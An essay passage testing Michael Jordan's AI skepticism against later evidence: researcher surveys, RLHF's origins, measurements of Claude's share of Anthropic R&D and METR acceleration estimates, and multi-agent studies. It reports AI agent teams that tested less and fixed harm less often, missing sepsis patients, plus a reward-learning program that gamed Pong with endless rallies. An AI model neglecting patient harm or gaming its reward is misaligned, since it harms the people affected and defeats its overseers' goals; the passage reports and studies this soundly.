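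Russell's last charge is that sceptics have failed to explain why superintelligent systems would stay under human control, and have not tried to explain why nobody will ever build them. This mostly doesn't apply to Jordan, who has never argued that such systems would be safe and who said in 2025 that AGI would happen someday. It applies more to his 2026 remark that he did not see self-improving algorithms getting out of control, and Russell could fairly ask him for his reasons.

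Russell also answers people who attribute the worry to ignorance. Jordan came close to doing so in 2020, when he said that Elon Musk knew very little about AI. Russell replies that Alan Turing, Good and Norbert Wiener all raised concerns, and that nobody could call them unqualified. Wiener would be hard for Jordan to dismiss, since Jordan traces the field's ideas back to him.

Jordan also complained in 2018 that the pursuit of human-like AI made people overlook more useful work. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) consider a similar argument, that talk of human extinction distracts from the harm AI does today. One step in that argument is that such talk increases hype and investment. They found no evidence for this and thought it simpler to suppose that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the worry. They add that more money could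 pay for work on both present and future harms. This does not fully answer Jordan, whose point is about what researchers try to build, because even with more funding a doctoral student usually has time for only one thesis.

### "I luckily never run into such people"

A reader of the 2014 interview might conclude from this remark that serious researchers did not believe in the singularity. By 2015 journalists were making a similar claim about the risks of AI, usually by quoting Ng and LeCun. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, replied that May with *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a Slate Star Codex post listing ten living researchers, plus Turing and Good, who had made strong statements about a near-term singularity or extreme risk from superintelligent AI. He included only eminent professors and well-respected scientists in industry.

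Russell comes first on the list, which also includes Andrew Davison, who studied robot vision at Imperial College London. Davison said, "at the risk of going out on a limb in the proper scientific circles", that he had taken the singularity very seriously since 2006. David McAllester, who had worked on machine learning for years, thought it inevitable that machines would design smarter versions of themselves. He recalled John McCarthy, who named the field, saying that human-level AI was between five and five hundred years away. Jordan's figure matches the far end of that range, but the near end is the reason to prepare early.

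Alexander chose these people for their opinions, so we can't tell from his list how common the opinions were. A reader, Harald K, added that people who are optimistic about AI are more likely to go into the field. Alexander answered that anyone who dismisses experts as biased should not also dismiss everyone else as ignorant, because that leaves nobody to trust. Another reader correctly replied that both groups could be untrustworthy for different reasons.

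According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its 2023 survey of thousands of AI researchers, the median answer was a 5% chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or something like it, though the median was 10% for one version of the question. AI researchers have no track record of forecasting extinctions, so the survey is weak evidence about the danger itself. It is much better evidence that the concern had become ordinary among them by 2023.

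Jordan may still have been telling the truth about 2014. Gomes asked about "a really big believer in the singularity", and a person can fear advanced AI without being one. People may also have kept their concerns quiet, as Davison's nervousness suggests. Russell reported that senior researchers who had never publicly shown concern were privately coming to think the field had to take the issue very seriously.

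Alexander didn't think believers and sceptics were really hostile camps. He thought both wanted a few bright people to begin work on the problem, without panic or bans, and differed mainly over how soon. Even LeCun, who called the singularity "so far out that we can write science fiction about it", said that people should think about the risk and design precautions. Jordan's comparison with science fiction in 2014 is compatible with that position, but his 2026 view that the subject was not even worth thinking about conflicts with it.

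LeCun cited Bengio to support the view that there was plenty of time, but Bengio later changed his mind. In the talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he recalled he had known some of the safety arguments for years without taking them seriously. Then he tried ChatGPT, which he said would have sounded like science fiction a few years earlier, and began to think about his grandchild's future.

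### Academic standing and truth

None of these people was answering Jordan's remark that the singularity is "not an academic discipline" but partly philosophy and partly literature. Jacob Steinhardt, Jordan's colleague in Berkeley's statistics department, came closest in *More Is Different for AI* (2022). He contrasts two approaches to the risks of machine learning, Engineering, which starts from the failures of existing systems, and Philosophy, which starts from thought experiments about very advanced ones. He concedes that Philosophy often sounds more like science fiction than computer science.

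Steinhardt began mostly on the Engineering side and came to think that most machine-learning researchers significantly underrate Philosophy. He based this on evidence that machine-learning systems had repeatedly changed in kind as they grew, which led him to expect that future systems would fail in ways no existing system does. Some of these failures might appear too quickly for engineers to wait for them before responding. He also thought that Philosophy underrates data, and that good experiments on today's systems can teach us a lot about later ones. An engineer like Jordan could accept all of this without treating the singularity as a discipline.

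By 2025 the academic positions had partly reversed. Swoboda and colleagues describe AI risk as a subject of intense academic work, while the case against worrying about it appeared mainly in interviews, blog posts and opinion pieces. The sceptics now have the weaker academic standing, but that is as poor an argument against Jordan as it was against the singularity.

Claims about a subject can be true even if it has no established discipline, and the leaders of an established discipline can be wrong. Slate Star Codex quotes Russell's example of Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, who said that nobody would ever feasibly extract energy from atoms. Less than twenty-four hours later, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

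But a field's standing does matter when deciding how far to trust its claims. In an established discipline, rivals check each other's work by methods they agree on, and outsiders can see how earlier predictions turned out. Writing about the singularity had little of this in 2014, so readers who couldn't judge the argument themselves had good reason to trust it less than a result in physics.

Matthew Graves argued in MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) that this reason weakens once the reader has heard the argument. If someone who looks like a crank gives good grounds for expecting AGI within a century, Graves wrote, it no longer matters much that the person looks like a crank. That is right when the reader can judge the grounds. In 2014, readers could only partly judge the grounds for expecting an intelligence explosion, because the crucial step concerned machines better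 at design than any person, and nobody had one to study. A careful reader should therefore have been less confident either way about whether an explosion would happen.

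## How do Jordan's claims stand against what AI has done since?

Twelve years after the 2014 interview, several of Jordan's claims can now be checked. He forecast very little about the singularity itself, but he said a good deal about what machine learning would and wouldn't soon do, and he gave dates for some of it.

### Algorithmic ideas

Jordan said in 2014 that, as far as he could tell, people who write about the singularity don't produce algorithmic ideas. He was reporting what he had seen so far, so later work can't make that report false. But the remark suggests that engineers could expect little from the subject, and a possible counterexample to that appeared within three years.

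Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, where the reward is a number that some formula assigns to its behavior. For many tasks nobody knows the right formula. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. A simple formula would often reward behavior that scores well but isn't what anyone wanted. Their method learns the formula from people's choices, in a loop:

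1. The program acts, at first more or less at random, and produces short clips of its behavior, each a second or two long.
2. A person watches two clips and picks the better one, or calls it a tie.
3. A separate neural network, the reward model, learns to score clips so that the ones people prefer get higher scores.
4. The program practices to get higher scores from the reward model, which produces new clips for people to compare.

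The reward model turns its scores into a prediction about the person:

chance of preferring A = e^(score of A) ÷ (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))

If clip A scores one point more than clip B, the predicted chance that the person prefers A is 73%. With a three-point lead, it is 95%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the choices people made. Chess ratings work similarly.

A simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons of video clips, which people made in less than an hour. In eight simpler robot tasks, training with 700 comparisons worked nearly as well as training with the true formula, though results on Atari games were more mixed. People had to keep comparing clips throughout training. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start, a program playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led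 to endless rallies.

OpenAI later used the method to train ChatGPT, having people compare written answers instead of clips, and it became a standard step in making a chatbot. Christiano and colleagues had developed it partly for safety. They wrote that the difficulty of writing reward formulas underlies concerns about misaligned AI, for which they cited Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. They also wrote that telling machines what people actually want would be a significant step towards addressing those concerns.

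The technique came from ordinary machine learning. Christiano and colleagues say they followed the same basic approach as Riad Akrour's group, which had published on much simpler problems in 2012 and 2014. The formula for predicting preferences comes from a 1952 statistical model. They trained the robots with trust region policy optimization, an algorithm Jordan invented with four others.

So Jordan was right about where algorithms come from. But concern about superintelligence helped motivate some able researchers to work on this problem, and the result has been very useful to engineers with no interest in the singularity. Somebody would probably have scaled up the method anyway, perhaps a few years later.

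### The forecasts of 2014

Jordan's most definite forecast was the "big-data winter". He told Gomes "I am predicting that", and gave it two to five years, or between late 2016 and late 2019. He expected money for data analysis to become very hard to get, but that didn't happen, and investment in machine learning grew over those years, although the phrase "big data" did go out of fashion.

Jordan also thought it would take decades to develop proper error bars for big data. Nobody can judge that forecast before the 2030s, but it looks sound so far, because in 2025 he could still show that a naive use of AlphaFold's predictions gave narrow error bars that missed the true value.

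Then there is the river. Jordan's example of a good language problem was "What's the second-biggest city in California that is not near a river?", and he said that Google was not likely to give a useful response. He was describing the search engine of 2014, not predicting that machines would never manage it. Chatbots now handle such sentences routinely, including the "not". (The question is harder than it looks, because Los Angeles, San Diego and San Jose all have rivers, so a good answer has to explain what counts as one.)

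Jordan wrongly expected researchers to start with one subject, such as geography, and perhaps to pay people to write down what they knew about it. He said progress always went "from something circumscribed to something less and less so". Language models instead learned from general text on nearly every subject at once. Jordan also expected that people would one day be surprised to find themselves having a natural conversation with their environment, and that prediction has held up much better than his 2020 view that real dialogue would not come in our lifetime.

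His caution about how well machines could handle a cluttered scene has also held up. In *Humanity’s First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) show a picture of coffee mugs and ask how many of the mugs at the front have no steam rising from them. The answer is four, and models from several companies get it wrong. On *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, models scored between 4.6% and 27.5% on counting and at most 50% on visual reasoning.

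Jordan expected "a slow accumulation of capabilities" and probably no single moment when people would want to announce a new intelligent entity. There has been no such moment, at least none that people agree on, but "slow" is harder to defend. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on an index combining many benchmarks rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before, with the change coming in April 2024.

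Progress has also come in jumps. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* examines Anthropic's own version of the index, on which Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, scored about eight points higher than a model released two months earlier. At the previous rate, that gain would have taken about six months. This isn't slow progress, though it is still far from a new entity in the universe.

### Machines that build machines

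In 2014 Jordan described the singularity as partly literature, and in 2026 he said that recursive self-improvement felt like a metaphor. That year Anthropic and several outside groups tried to find out how far such self-improvement was already happening.

In September Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic measured AI's share of its research and development by first drawing about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorting them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people did the work, and a separate Claude grader rated how much of it AI did.

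By August, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. Leading a task means doing most of it from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but it did none of it fully autonomously.

One weakness of the 26% figure is that Claude graded its own contribution. The figure also measures Claude's share of the work, not how fast the company advances. If Claude did its share instantly and everything else took as long as before, the work as a whole would go only about a third faster. The gain could be much larger if the remaining tasks also became quicker.

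The best outside evidence on the speed of AI progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed employees and studied internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

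Jordan wanted error bars like these, and they are useful because the low end is close to no speed-up. METR acknowledges that its guess that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration is much less certain than the growth figure. Outsiders can't properly check that guess either, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

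Even so, expectations had moved quickly. Anthropic had earlier estimated that doubling overall progress would take about ten times the productivity gain that AI was then giving its employees. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* was very skeptical of that estimate and guessed that speeding up people's work fivefold would be enough. By November Anthropic was telling investors that it might "imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes the threshold as roughly twice the fastest sustained earlier rate, with AI as a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thinks that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

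The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used this evidence, which runs to the autumn of 2026, to predict what comes next. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take METR's figures to mean that AI alone is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. They now think an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

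The forecasters used several methods, whose central dates for the automated researcher range from February 2027 to mid-2028. The agreement between these methods is limited evidence, because several of them extend recent trends at the same company and one relies on Claude's ratings of its own work. The forecasters' record is also a reason for some caution. In August, they wrote in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had hardly changed and that they felt somewhat more confident. Even their most aggressive model then gave less than a 4% chance of the acceleration they now infer for November. Because they erred by expecting too little acceleration, their mistake doesn't support Jordan's view.

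Whether there will be an intelligence explosion depends on whether the speed-up leads to further speed-ups. If progress doubles in speed and stays at that rate, progress that would have taken ten years takes five. If the speed instead doubles again each year, to four times and then eight times the old rate, the same progress takes two and a half years. METR's estimate of a doubling fits the start of either path.

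It is therefore no longer accurate to call self-improvement a "metaphor". At Anthropic, at least, AI does a growing and measurable share of the work of building its successors. Good's intelligence explosion is still a forecast, because it requires machines that are better than people at the whole job, and in August Claude did none of the measured work entirely by itself.

### Parts and systems

Jordan's emphasis on whole systems has held up better than his timing. He told Gomes that engineers would eventually "have to give real guarantees", and they still can't give them for the best models, even on easy questions. Kelly and colleagues, who work at Google, wrote 544 prompts that most people can answer, in groups of four close variants, and tested 18 models on them. They chose the original questions partly because some model had already failed them, so the scores overstate everyday error rates.

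The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required them to be right every time, across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, the average fell to 85.8%. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Small failure rates matter more in a system than in a single conversation. A ten-step process works only 74% of the time if each step is 97% reliable and the errors are independent.

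Combining several models can also create failures that none of them would have alone. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared a single AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with tools) with a team of one manager and eight coders that all ran on the same model. In one task, the agent and the team each had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, which is fatal in this exercise if missed. The program was supposed to catch 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient.

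It couldn't do both, because treatment cost $4,000, discharge cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Even a program that treated 27 of them and nobody else would cost $1,445 a patient. So the agents had to choose how far to favor safety, and the teams mostly favored it less. A better model doesn't reliably make a better team. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's program had a detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's, so it missed about 16 more of the 28 patients. With two weaker models, the gap was five points or less. But in a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points.

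The main cause in the sepsis task was what psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams kept to their own modules, tested the finished program less often, and were less likely to fix harm when they found it. Once Srinivasan and colleagues accounted for those behaviors, the estimated gap between the single agent and the team shrank by 84%. The explanation worked less well for the news task. Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, and having the manager write a safety specification both helped, but peer review and group chats did not reliably help. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, but the failure closely resembles the one in Jordan's ultrasound story, where nobody was responsible for whether the parts fitted together.

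Agents that work for different people have further problems. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent serving several users with a team in which each user had their own agent. In its 77 scenarios, the users shared something scarce, such as a clinic's calendar or a computing budget. When researchers shared a computing budget, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the best possible result, compared with 64% for the single agent. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10%.

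Some of the faults were in the system connecting the agents. In group orders for food or travel, other agents almost always sent a user's special request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent often paid before receiving it. Without changing the models, Paliskara and colleagues reran failed orders with the checkout locked until the agent had read its messages. With Opus 5, 73% of these orders then honored the request, compared with 46% when they were rerun without the lock.

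Jordan's ducks have a counterpart in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), which describes drivers who all receive the same traffic warning. Agents that run on one model tend to respond in the same way and so crowd together, as ducks would if they all headed for the same side of the lake. Of the 240 people in the study, 129 averaged less than 60 minutes for the journey, and no agent did.

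These studies support Jordan's claim that how a system's parts are arranged matters as well as the parts themselves, but they give less support to his preference for collectives. In both studies of teams, a single agent with all the information usually did better than a team whose members each had a small part of it. The fixes that worked were mostly adding leaders, clearer instructions and software checks, and none of the studies tested the markets and contracts that Jordan favors. The safety lead was also another copy of the same model, which leaves room for Shah's objection that a sufficiently intelligent machine could do the system engineering too.
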